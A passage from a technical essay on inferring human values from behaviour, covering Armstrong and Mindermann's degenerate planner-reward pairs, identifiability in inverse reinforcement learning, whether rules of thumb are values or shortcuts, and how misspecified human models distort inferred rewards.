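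Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy. The greedy planner seems slower, because it has to run the policy once for every action. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this with a planner that recognises the code for R<sub>π</sub> and just runs the policy inside it, which works if planners can read a reward function's source code. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest.

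### Is the sensible explanation complicated?

The results so far show that bad explanations are simple. Occam's razor favours them only if the sensible explanation is also clearly more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is but do not prove it, and they call their arguments mostly qualitative. A sensible explanation (they call it "reasonable") is one that is compatible with human judgements about what is rational. A formal definition of that would probably already solve the problem.

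Their main argument is that a sensible pair has to contain much more detail than a degenerate one. In one well-known experiment, people who were reminded of the last digits of their social security numbers would pay more for various goods when those digits were higher. Most people would call this effect, known as anchoring, a bias. A sensible pair has to specify how large the bias is for each person and each product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need none of this detail, because nobody ever makes a mistake under the indifferent and greedy pairs, and everybody makes one at every step under the anti-greedy pair.

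They add that judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, people disagree about the rational answer to standard puzzles about risk, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible pair would therefore contain information about whoever distinguished the observed person's values from their mistakes, as well as about that person. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to make this distinction without finding one.

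A critic can accept all of this and still reject the conjecture. Human behaviour is complicated too, so the conjecture depends on whether the sensible pair is longer than the shortest description of that behaviour. If people's actions come from wants and a planning process, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain both. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, since they are built out of that program.

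Armstrong and Mindermann's best reply is that a sensible pair yields both the policy and a measure of how far each choice falls short of what the person wants. Including that measure makes the pair longer unless the policy determines it in some simple way, and nobody has found such a way. This is some evidence for the conjecture but is far from a proof. Even if the critic is right, the pair with the opposite values differs in length from the sensible one by at most c, so Occam's razor would favour one over the other by only a very small margin.

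An assistant takes the reward function away from the planner and acts on it alone, so a poor division between the two leads directly to bad decisions. In physics, a poor division between initial conditions and laws does no harm as long as the two together predict what happens. A critic might overlook this difference and complain that the argument proves too much, since one could also build a degenerate pair in physics, with nothing at the start and a law that everything happens just as it did, and few people conclude that simplicity is useless there.

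### What can be recovered when the planner is known

Most IRL methods avoid the theorem by fixing the planner in advance, which leaves a much milder ambiguity. Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out exactly how much remains in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For a person known to be Boltzmann-rational, two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if they differ by some combination of two changes.

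One change is potential shaping. Give every state s a score Φ(s), and alter the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows, where γ is the discount factor, the share of its weight that a reward keeps with each step of delay:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Each step subtracts the score of the state the person leaves from their reward and adds the discounted score of the state they enter. Over a whole route these terms cancel, except for the one at the start, which is the same whatever the person does next, so their choices don't change. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* credits this limit on what behaviour can reveal to the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, and adds that it holds however rich the data are.

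The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. If an action has two equally likely outcomes, rewards of 1,000 and −1,000 produce the same choices as rewards of zero for both.

Neither change does harm as long as the environment stays the same, because all the compatible reward functions rank every policy in the same order. An assistant with enough data from a truly Boltzmann-rational person could therefore plan for them as well as if it knew their reward function. If the person chose perfectly, the data would identify the best policies but, in all but the simplest environments, not the ranking of the others. A perfect chooser makes no mistakes, so the assistant couldn't use the frequency of mistakes to infer how much worse the other options are.

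The guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes. If the odds of the two outcomes above shift from 50:50 to 51:49, the action with rewards of 1,000 and −1,000 becomes worth 20 points on average, while the action with two zeros is still worth nothing. Larger rewards would widen the gap. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change to the transition probabilities, however slight, some of the compatible reward functions are as far apart as the paper's measure of distance allows. The same is true of a slight change to the discount factor, unless actions make no difference to what happens next.

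More observation can resolve this kind of ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that watching a person in two sufficiently different environments can identify the reward function up to a constant. But adding environments cannot resolve the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because the indifferent planner fits what the person does in every one.

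The two-environment result still requires the observer to know how the person chooses and what they believe. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats behaviour as the result of a discount factor, a reward function and beliefs about what actions lead to. To recover one of these, analysts have to restrict the others. They may assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Or, in a game where it is safe to assume the server wants to win, they can treat the reward as known and infer the server's beliefs.

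Hidden beliefs matter even for a chooser with no biases. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that always picks the treatment it expects to work best. Two causal models of the disease agree on everything observed so far, but they make different predictions if another drug fixes the patients' blood pressure. Under one model, the two treatments would then succeed 20% and 80% of the time, and under the other, 80% and 40%. An observer who knows the AI's goal and its full record, but not which model it believes, cannot tell which treatment it would choose.

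### People who discount the future unevenly

Knowing the planner helps less when the planner is realistic. Standard IRL assumes exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Much evidence suggests that people discount hyperbolically, so that the value falls steeply at first and more slowly later. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies what can be inferred from the behaviour of such people.

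In their example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16 at the next step, and the benefits are worth 30 at the step after that. The person gives these steps weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Beforehand, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so joining seems a good idea. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they would rather go home.

Such a person might be one of three types. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises, a naive one joins and then goes home, and a sophisticated one foresees going home and never joins. With exponential discounting, all three would behave identically. Skalse and Abate gave each type random errors like those in the Boltzmann model, and assumed that the observer knows the person's type, discounting and error rate.

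In nearly all environments that end after a limited number of steps, every reward function has another that produces exactly the same behaviour but a different best policy under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the exponential discount factor equals the weight the person gives to the next step relative to the present one.

Suppose someone gives the next step half the weight of the present. A task that costs 1 now and pays 2 at the next step is worth nothing to them overall, just like a task that costs nothing and pays nothing. They treat the two alike, so their choices cannot show which one they face. To someone with a discount factor of 0.9, the first task is worth 0.8, which is better than doing nothing. An assistant trying to help this person plan more patiently would need to know which task it was.

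The result also covers people who give full weight to the next few steps and ignore everything later, which is a rule of thumb in the ordinary sense. An observer who correctly identified that rule might still not know enough to advise someone who wanted to look further ahead.

### The assumptions that observation cannot supply

How much an observer can learn about a person's values therefore depends on how much they assume about how that person chooses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) compares a weak assumption with a strong one for people who are still finding out what they like. The weak assumption is that the person's average shortfall from the best option shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can then learn which option is best, but no method is guaranteed to learn how much better it is. For example, someone who settles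 on thrillers after trying other films may like them slightly more than comedies, or much more.

The method that finds the best option assigns all the reward to whatever the person did last. This is the same reward function as in the greedy pair, and it works because the method only has to match what the person ends up doing. Under the strong assumption, the person gradually becomes Boltzmann-rational with a known β. The observer can then work out the sizes of the rewards, up to a constant, from how often the person picks each option. The recorded actions could be the same in both cases, so the extra knowledge comes from the assumption.

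Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative when they concern what people are likely to value or what counts as choosing well. Observation cannot supply these assumptions. People routinely judge what others want, and their judgements often agree, even though the theorem applies to human observers too. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from watching behaviour.

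A program might be able to get those assumptions from people. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which programmers label a few examples, such as marking a case of anchoring as a bias. The program uses these labels to work out roughly what a preference is, and can then learn more from psychology papers and novels, which are full of information about what people want.

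In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, a few labels are not enough because biases and preferences do not form two tidy groups. He thinks that anchoring is formally very close to a taste and quite unlike racial bias or hindsight bias. A program might therefore learn a concept of preference that mixes the two and fails on cases nobody had labelled. Giving the program more text to read would not fix this. One of his examples is a line attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. A human reader wonders whether the quotation is genuine and what Herodotus had lived through. A program without that background could predict that someone would write such a sentence without learning anything about what anyone prefers.

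Nobody has shown which scenario is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves see "no reason for despair" and hope that a few minimal assumptions would let an observer infer the rest from data.

The weak assumption that people want something and usually act to get it excludes the indifferent and anti-greedy pairs. The greedy pair easily satisfies it, because a woman who values following her rule never makes a mistake. Assuming that people are more rational only makes this pair more plausible. To exclude it, the observer has to assume something about values, for instance that the woman cares about what happens to patients and not about the act of choosing. Even then, nothing she does shows whether dependents are all she values or only a shortcut she uses.

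## When a rule is a shortcut and when it is a value

To judge whether a program has misread someone's motive, we have to decide whether the person's rule is a value or a shortcut. Psychologists, philosophers and economists disagree about how to distinguish the two, and an assistant would act differently on a person's behalf depending on which answer it followed.

Their positions are easier to compare on a single case. A man takes a survey about car safety. Each question describes a device, what it would cost and how many lives it would save, and asks whether the manufacturer should fit it. The least cost-effective device would cost $100 million and save four lives, or $25 million per life. He says yes to every device. An additive model fitted to his answers implies that he values a life at $25 million or more, but he would say that nobody should trade lives against money at all.

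### Three accounts of one refusal

The legal scholar Sunstein (2005) argues that people use rules of thumb throughout their moral thinking, and that these rules produce moral errors. When a moral question is hard, people answer an easier one. In the man's case, the easier question might be whether anyone would be knowingly causing a death. A rule against knowingly causing death works well in ordinary life but gives wrong answers when applied to everything. Governments build highways knowing that some people will die on them, and few of us think this is wrong. On this account, the man cares about people's welfare, and his rule usually serves it.

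Sunstein's evidence suggests that people react to a company's calculation more than to the deaths. They punish a company that weighs costs against lives before leaving out a safety device, even if it put a high value on each life. They are more lenient towards a company that takes a "risk" without working out how many people will die. Sunstein also makes an untested prediction about two companies with ten million customers each. One knows its product will kill ten people, and the other knows its product carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. He expects people to punish the first more severely, although the expected number of deaths is the same.

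Sunstein holds that we can recognise such errors without endorsing any contentious moral view. An experiment on airbags supports this fairly well. People chose between a car with a 2% chance of death in a serious crash and a car with a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag would kill them. More than two-thirds chose the first car. When the airbag wasn't mentioned, people preferred a 1.01% risk to a 2% risk. Sunstein thinks people misapplied a sound rule about punishing betrayals of trust. Someone might really care that much about not being killed by a safety device, but they would have to care enough to nearly double their risk of dying in a serious crash.

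The man's refusal is harder to call an error. To call it one, Sunstein has to assume that the consequences of a law or policy matter, and he accepts that some of his opponents will deny this. He also accepts that they could call utilitarianism itself a rule of thumb, one that usually agrees with morality and sometimes goes badly wrong.

*Moral Satisficing* (Gigerenzer, 2010) rejects the assumption that a rule of thumb is second-best to a fuller calculation. A simple rule can do better when people have to estimate the consequences and their probabilities. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method of choosing the best mix of investments, but he divided his own retirement savings equally among the alternatives. With 50 investments, his method would need about 500 years of data to do better than an equal split. If estimates of lives saved are as unreliable as estimates of investment returns,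 the man might do well to ignore the price.

Gigerenzer also doubts that people are following rules like "don't kill". He thinks they more often follow general social rules, such as doing what their peers do or accepting the default. About 12% of Germans are potential organ donors, compared with 99.9% of the French, and he attributes the gap to the default, since Germans have to opt in and the French have to opt out. Perhaps the man refuses because everyone he knows would refuse, in which case his answers reveal little about how he values lives or money.

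However, Gigerenzer does not deny that a rule can miss its goal. Parents who divide their time equally among three children every day will give the middle child less over their childhood, because the eldest and the youngest each have some years with fewer siblings at home. These parents want to treat their children equally, but their rule fails to do so. A rule of thumb can therefore hide a different motive even if nobody could have calculated the best action.

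In *Is Deontology a Heuristic?*, Sunstein defines deontologists as people who believe that some actions are wrong even if they have good consequences. Immanuel Kant argued in 1785 that anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while a person has a dignity above all price. On this view, the man's rule is itself his value, rather than a shortcut that serves some other value well or badly. A deontologist can also accept Sunstein's evidence, because if putting a price on a life is itself wrong, people are right to be angrier with the company that did it.

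The three accounts imply different actions when $100 million could pay for either the device or a vaccination programme that would save forty people. If the man's rule is a shortcut for protecting people, an assistant should choose the vaccines, and the additive model leads to the same choice. Someone who ranked lives above any amount of money would also choose them, since both options cost the same. But a strict deontologist might hold that the manufacturer must not leave its customers to die in order to save money, whatever else the money could do. If the man was copying his peers, the assistant would do better to find out what he wants in some other way.

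### Setting some choices aside

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge what is good for people from their choices, without asking why they made them. They separate the options from the conditions in which a person chooses, such as the order of a list, the default or a number the person has just seen. One option counts as better than another if the person never picks the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions. If the person's choices between two options conflict, the criterion does not rank them.

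This ranking never forms a cycle, even for someone whose choices between pairs do. Suppose A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A. An option is never picked when one ranked above it is available, so the person could pick nothing from a set of all three. But people do pick something, and if this person picks A, then C does not rank above A.

The man with the car survey never picks the money when he could save the lives, so saving lives ranks higher than the money under all three accounts of his refusal. A shortcut that someone always follows produces no conflicting choices, so the criterion treats it just like a value.

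Bernheim and Rangel go further and exclude choices they call suspect, in which the person misunderstood the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look only to the left, which doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. The misunderstanding might come from attention, memory, a bad forecast or slow learning. Evidence of it might come from a brain scan or a simple test of what the person knew. They define a mistake as a suspect choice that the person's other choices contradict.

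This works for the pedestrians, but rules of thumb are harder to handle because they leave out information by design. Bernheim and Rangel would let an analyst exclude a choice if the person ignored critical information. The woman in the kidney example ignored years of life, which are critical information only if she cares about them. If she doesn't, she was right to ignore them. So an analyst would have to know her values before deciding which of her choices to learn them from.

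### Is there a true preference underneath?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) criticises a wider family of methods that treat inconsistent choices as errors and reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those errors. It argues that these methods model a person as an inner rational agent, with complete and consistent preferences, inside a faulty psychological shell. It says that nobody has explained how this inner agent reasons, or why its preferences would be consistent.

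Their main example is Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings along with perfect intelligence, memory, information and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit is, but this may not settle which is better for him. If it doesn't, he breaks no principle of sound reasoning by taking whichever is displayed more prominently, and Joe has no true preference between the two for a cafeteria manager to serve.

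Infante and colleagues treat Bernheim and Rangel's approach as closely related to these methods. This seems only partly fair, because Bernheim and Rangel do not claim to recover a hidden preference, and if none of Joe's choices were suspect, they would not rank cake against fruit. The criticism applies mainly to their exclusion of suspect choices.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. He argues that purification needs only structural rationality, so it doesn't have to assume an inner agent. This answers the charge of bad psychology but doesn't settle which consistent preferences are Joe's, since he could become consistent by always taking the cake or by always taking the fruit.

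The psychologist Paul Slovic long argued that people often construct their preferences while answering a question. In experiments that he and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, many people chose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. Infante and colleagues describe a similar result with coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it wanted $7.12. The difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether the first figure is too low or the second too high.

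People seem to construct some judgements about lives in the same way. Sunstein cites surveys in which people chose between saving lives now and saving more lives in a hundred years. Their answers implied that one life today was worth 45 in a hundred years. But when a researcher asked people to compare a death from pollution next year with one in a hundred years, most called them equally bad. If a program inferred a discount rate from either survey, that rate would mostly reflect how the question was asked.

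A program cannot misread a preference that was constructed like this, because there is no earlier motive to get wrong. But not all preferences are constructed. Even Infante and colleagues accept that someone who overpays for electricity because the tariffs are confusing has made a mistake, since everyone prefers to pay less for the same product. Construction is most plausible for questions that people have never considered. The man with the car survey might have thought about the price of a life for years, or he might have made up his rule at the first question and kept to it.

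### Three tests and where they fail

A researcher might tell whether a rule is a value or a shortcut by asking the same question in different words. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that saves 200 for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same programmes are described by the number who will die, most prefer the gamble. Anyone who switches is responding to something besides the number of lives.

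Switching doesn't show which answer reflects the person's values, though. A consistent answer doesn't prove much either, because a respondent who always decides by dependents will give the same answer however the researcher phrases the question. The man's refusal could be equally stable whether it is a principle or a habit.

The researcher could also ask people whether they endorse their rule on reflection. Kahneman and Sunstein (2005), in *Cognitive Psychology of Moral Intuitions*, discuss moral dumbfounding, in which people hold a moral intuition that they cannot justify. Such an intuition could be a basic value rather than a shortcut, since people cannot give reasons for their most basic values either. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, quotes David Hume's example of a man who exercises for his health and wants health because sickness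 is painful, but can give no reason for hating pain.

People can also endorse a rule while knowing it is a shortcut. The man might think that anyone who starts pricing lives will find reasons to price them low, and that refusing every time is safer. Sunstein grants that crude rules may lead to fewer moral mistakes than judging case by case, especially when self-interest is involved. Gigerenzer warns that people are often unaware of the rules they follow, so they may endorse a rule they do not use.

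A third test is to show people the consequences of their choices and see whether they then choose differently. The statistician Leonard Savage tried this on himself when he found that two of his choices broke the axioms of his own theory of rational decision. He preferred a guaranteed $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000.

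Savage then redescribed all four gambles as lotteries with 100 tickets. In each choice, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever gamble he takes, so only the other 11 matter, and those 11 offer the same prizes in both choices. He asked himself whether he would give up a guaranteed $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of winning $2.5 million, and decided he would not. He therefore reversed his second choice and felt he had corrected an error.

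Infante and colleagues point out that Savage had added a third choice and decided to trust it over the other two. That was reasonable, but someone else might have trusted a different choice and settled on the opposite preferences. Bernheim and Rangel see a related problem with letting people judge between their own conflicting choices. The judgement is itself a choice, and if it needs another choice to support it, there is no natural place to stop.

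Even a clear change in an agent's choices is ambiguous evidence of its values. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an essay by Armstrong, describes a simple agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. The agent's complete program is compatible with three explanations: the switch overrode what the agent wanted, freed it to do what it had wanted all along, or changed what it wants.

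An argument can work like that switch. If the man hears about the vaccination programme and drops his rule, he may have realised he always cared about saving lives, or he may have been talked out of a principle. If he keeps his rule, he may be a deontologist or just stubborn. The researcher also has to decide which consequences to show him. A researcher who shows him the number of lives saved is assuming that this is what should change his mind.

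### Why anchoring looks like a bias

All three tests produce more behaviour, and the impossibility theorem implies that interpreting behaviour requires assumptions that can't be derived from it. Yet people still agree about some cases. Armstrong ends his essay by asking how we can be so certain that anchoring, in which an arbitrary number changes what people will pay, is a bias and not an odd reward function.

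Bernheim and Rangel offer a partial answer. They distinguish conditions that affect only a person's experience of an option from conditions that belong to the act of choosing. A car's colour is part of the experience, and it stays the same if someone else picks the car. The number a shopper saw before naming a price for some wine is part of the act of choosing. It does not change the wine, so an assistant buying the wine for the shopper can ignore it.

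This explains why anchoring is a bias without identifying the right price. Suppose the shopper would pay up to $10 after seeing a low number and up to $25 after seeing a high one. By Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, at $8 buying the wine is better than not buying it, and at $30 it is worse. At $15, the criterion doesn't rank the two options.

The explanation also depends on the assumption that people value what they get and not how they came to choose it. Almost everyone accepts this for wine. A deontologist rejects it for the man's refusal, because the rule forbids a way of choosing, namely weighing a life against money. Bernheim and Rangel let analysts draw the line between options and conditions elsewhere, but where they draw it will then reflect the analysts' own moral views. We may be so sure about anchoring only because no serious moral view gives weight to the number.

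### Inferring values from other values

Another source of evidence is what else a person values. De Font-Reaulx argues that people's values are connected by their beliefs about what leads to what, so a program can infer some values from others. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten other things that people care about, such as their health. He writes the value of an outcome o as

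$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Here r(o) is the value the person places on outcome o for its own sake. Each impact term measures how much the person expects o to change the chances of some other outcome x<sub>i</sub>, weighted by how much that outcome matters to them. Suppose Miriam rates catching flu at −100 and believes a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. If she cares about vaccination only as protection from flu, being vaccinated is worth 15 to her. If she learned she was already immune, it would be worth nothing. A program that inferred only that Miriam finds vaccination rewarding would not predict this change.

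The formula makes the difference between a shortcut and a value precise. If the man's refusal to trade lives against money is a pure shortcut, its r(o) is zero, and its worth comes from the lives it protects. If it is a value, r(o) is large, and the refusal keeps its worth even when it protects nobody. One could therefore look for cases in which refusing leads to more deaths and see whether he still refuses.

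People who use rules of thumb do not redo this sum every time, because they use the rule to avoid the calculation. The man may therefore keep refusing out of habit even when refusing no longer achieves what he wants, and his persistence would then look like a large r(o). The method also has to know what he believes, and de Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do about values that rest on false beliefs, such as those of a smoker who thinks smoking is harmless.

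The approach is more useful for noticing that a motive is missing. Suppose the woman in the kidney example sees her doctor regularly, worries about her father's heart and gives money to cancer research. It would be strange if she did not care at all how long a transplant patient lived. Her other values are a good reason to doubt that the weight on years of life is near zero, as the program estimated, but they do not show what it should be.

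## How far a small error about the person distorts the inferred values

No assumption about how people choose will ever be exactly right. Researchers have worked out conditions under which a program with a nearly right assumption will infer nearly right values, but people who follow a rule of thumb do not meet them.

### Measuring the two errors

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) compares the error in the assumed model of a person with the error in the inferred reward function. It measures the model error by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between a choice's true probability and its probability under the model, averaged over the choices the person actually makes. A perfect model has a divergence of zero. If someone picks A over B 90% of the time, a model that predicts 80% has a divergence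 of 0.037. A model that predicts 99% has a divergence of 0.144, because it gives only a 1% probability to a choice the person makes 10% of the time.

Hong and colleagues use two versions of this measure. The worst-case version takes the largest divergence across all situations and reward functions. The average version covers only the situations the person reaches, given what they actually want.

The reward error is the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters, such as the weights on dependents and years of life. Hong and colleagues do not measure how badly an assistant would perform with the inferred reward, because in some environments even a tiny error in the parameters could make it perform much worse.

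### A tiny error that ruins the inference

Their first theorem applies when actions vary continuously, like how hard a driver presses a pedal. For any recorded actions, any assumed model and any limit on the model error, however small, there could be a person who stays within the limit, even by the worst-case measure, but for whom the reward error is more than half the largest possible value. The recorded actions are the ones this person was most likely to take, so the reward error isn't due to unusual data.

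In their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ describes what the person likes, with low numbers best when θ is near 0 and high numbers best when it is near 1. The observer sees the person choose 1 once and concludes that θ is near 1. But suppose that people who like low numbers also greatly overrate numbers in a narrow range around 1. The choice is then better evidence that θ is near 0. The range can be so narrow that the observer's model of the person is almost exactly right overall, yet the only recorded choice falls within that range.

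Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to occur exactly where the observer happened to look. That seems fair, and it led them to search for conditions that exclude such cases.

### When the damage is limited

Write θ\* for the true reward parameters, θ̃ for the inferred ones, π\* for the person's policy and π̃ for the assumed model. Their second main theorem states that

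$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

The right-hand side is the average model error multiplied by 2/c. The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which both the person's policy and the assumed model must meet. It requires the logarithm of any choice's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, to bend downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c.

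The program picks the reward function that makes the data most probable under its model. The true reward function may fit less well, but with plenty of data the shortfall is no larger than the model error. Curvature determines how far apart the two functions can be. If the fit worsens sharply away from the best reward function, any function that fits almost as well must be close to it, but if the fit barely changes, such a function could be far away. With a model error of 0.01, the inferred parameters are within 0.2 of the true ones if the curvature c is 0.5, but the limit rises to 1.4 if c is 0.01.

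The condition roughly means that if raising a reward has made an option less attractive, raising it further cannot make the option attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a simple exception on a nine-square grid, where moving up from the centre is best when a parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

The guarantee is also weaker for people who choose reliably. In a Bradley-Terry model with one weight and options that differ by one unit, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the choice. This is 0.25 for a coin toss but 0.0099 at 99%. If the possible weights include one that makes a choice 99% likely, the multiplier 2/c is at least 202, compared with 8 for a coin toss.

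A later paper, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), finds a similar relationship for rewards learned from comparisons when the program is slightly wrong about how its environment works. With suitable tuning, the added bias shrinks with the square root of the error in the program's beliefs, so halving the bias requires cutting that error to a quarter.

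### Experiments with one unknown number

Hong and colleagues tested their more hopeful theorem on three grids of 8 by 4 squares. A simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a waypoint worth 1. Lava lay on the way, and each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The observer assumed that the person was noisily rational and had accurate beliefs, and inferred the value of the goal from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. In fact, the person either underestimated the chance of going astray or was short-sighted. In all three grids, a small error in the model of the person led to a small error in the inferred reward.

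The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer inferred the pad's horizontal position from batches of 10,000 recorded observations. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines pushed, and others were still learning to fly.

Ten people then played the game with simpler controls. They often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate them and gave the observer a series of models that blended this imitation with a near-optimal pilot. The reward error shrank as the imitation's share of the blend grew.

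These results are encouraging but narrow. The observer had only one number to infer, so it could not mistake one motive for another. Every model in the last experiment also lay on a direct path to the correct one, but researchers trying to improve a model of people do not know where the correct one lies.

The theory also promises much less than the experiments delivered. Hong and colleagues derived a limit on the model error that results from a wrong discount factor:

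$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

Here |A| is the number of actions, R<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward, and the two γs are the assumed and true discount factors. The grids have five actions and a top reward of 3. If the assumed factor is 0.98 and the true one is 0.97, the limit is 500, which is so high that it rules out almost nothing.

### Why take-the-best does not qualify

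Hong and colleagues do not discuss rules of thumb, so applying their conditions to take-the-best goes beyond what they claim. Suppose a person uses take-the-best to compare patients, going through the features in order of weight. With two features, dependents and years of life, all weights that put dependents first produce the same choices, whether they are 2 and 1 or 500 and 1. The log-probability of a choice therefore stays constant as the weights vary, unless their order changes, when it can jump. Five features have 120 possible orders, so the log-probability of a choice can take at most 120 values.

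A flat surface has no curvature, so no c above zero meets the condition, and a surface with jumps is not concave. The theorem also assumes that a single set of weights fits the person best, but every set with the right order fits equally well. Tallying has the same problem, because it uses only whether each feature counts for or against an option.

The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for people who use these rules. The kidney survey shows that the inferred weights can then be bad, though they need not be. Its answers fitted both weights that made dependents worth 11 years of life and weights that made them worth 500. When either pair of weights is multiplied by ten, the model error is less than 0.00005.

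A program could try to recover only the order of the features, which a varied enough set of choices would reveal. It would then have learned the person's rule, but not how much the person cares about each feature.

*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that when a choice is almost certain, a small error in its estimated probability can also greatly change predictions about other pairs. People who strictly follow a rule make such near-certain choices. Suppose people pick A over C 99% of the time and C over B 2% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model uses these figures to predict the choice between A and B. If training puts the first figure at 99.99%, the model predicts A over B with 99.5% probability. If training puts it at 98.01%, the prediction is 50%.

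### When no reward function fits

Some rules of thumb produce choices that no reward function can reproduce, but the program will return one anyway. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training finds the Bradley-Terry model with the lowest average KL divergence from the real choice probabilities. The average weights each pair of options by how often it appears in the data.

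The inferred values can depend on how often each question is asked. Suppose someone chooses in a circle, picking A over B, B over C and C over A, each nine times in ten. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best-fitting model treats the options as equally good. If the first two pairs each appear ten times as often as the third, the best-fitting model ranks A above B and B above C. It then predicts A over C with 95% probability, although the person picks C nine times in ten.

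More data does not solve this problem. Pukdee and colleagues trained models on up to 131,072 simulated comparisons. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points when the simulated choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, but was still 6.6 points when they did not, even though the learned scores were approaching those of the closest Bradley-Terry model.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

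*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) identifies which kinds of error do no harm in the standard models, assuming unlimited data. It uses two standards of success. The weaker requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

The Boltzmann model meets the weaker standard for anyone who might take any action but takes the best one most often. Suppose someone picks the best of three options 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The model will identify the best option, but it will treat the other two as equal, even if one is nearly as good as the best and the other is terrible. The model meets the stronger standard only if the person is Boltzmann-rational and the observer is wrong about nothing except possibly β. A model that assumes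 perfect choices tolerates no error, even by the weaker standard.

If the woman in the kidney example values years of life as well as dependents, she may usually pick the patient who is worse by her own values in some pairs. Even the weaker guarantee would then not cover her, because it covers a shortcut only where the shortcut usually leads to the choice that is best by the person's own values.

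*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises this work as showing that a wrong model of the person almost always produces a wrong reward function. That summary is fair if the reward function has to rank every policy correctly, but too strong if it only has to identify the best policies.

### Slightly wrong about patience or beliefs

Both standards are all-or-nothing, so they cannot distinguish a small error from a large one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace them with a measure of the distance between two reward functions. Before comparing the functions, it removes differences that do not affect how they rank policies, such as potential shaping, and scales both to the same size. A distance of 0 means they rank policies in the same order, 1 means the opposite order, and about 0.5 means they are unrelated.

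Skalse and Abate reject the squared distance that Hong and colleagues use. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 leaves the ranking unchanged but produces a huge squared distance from the original. Two reward functions with opposite rankings can be very close by this measure if all their rewards are small.

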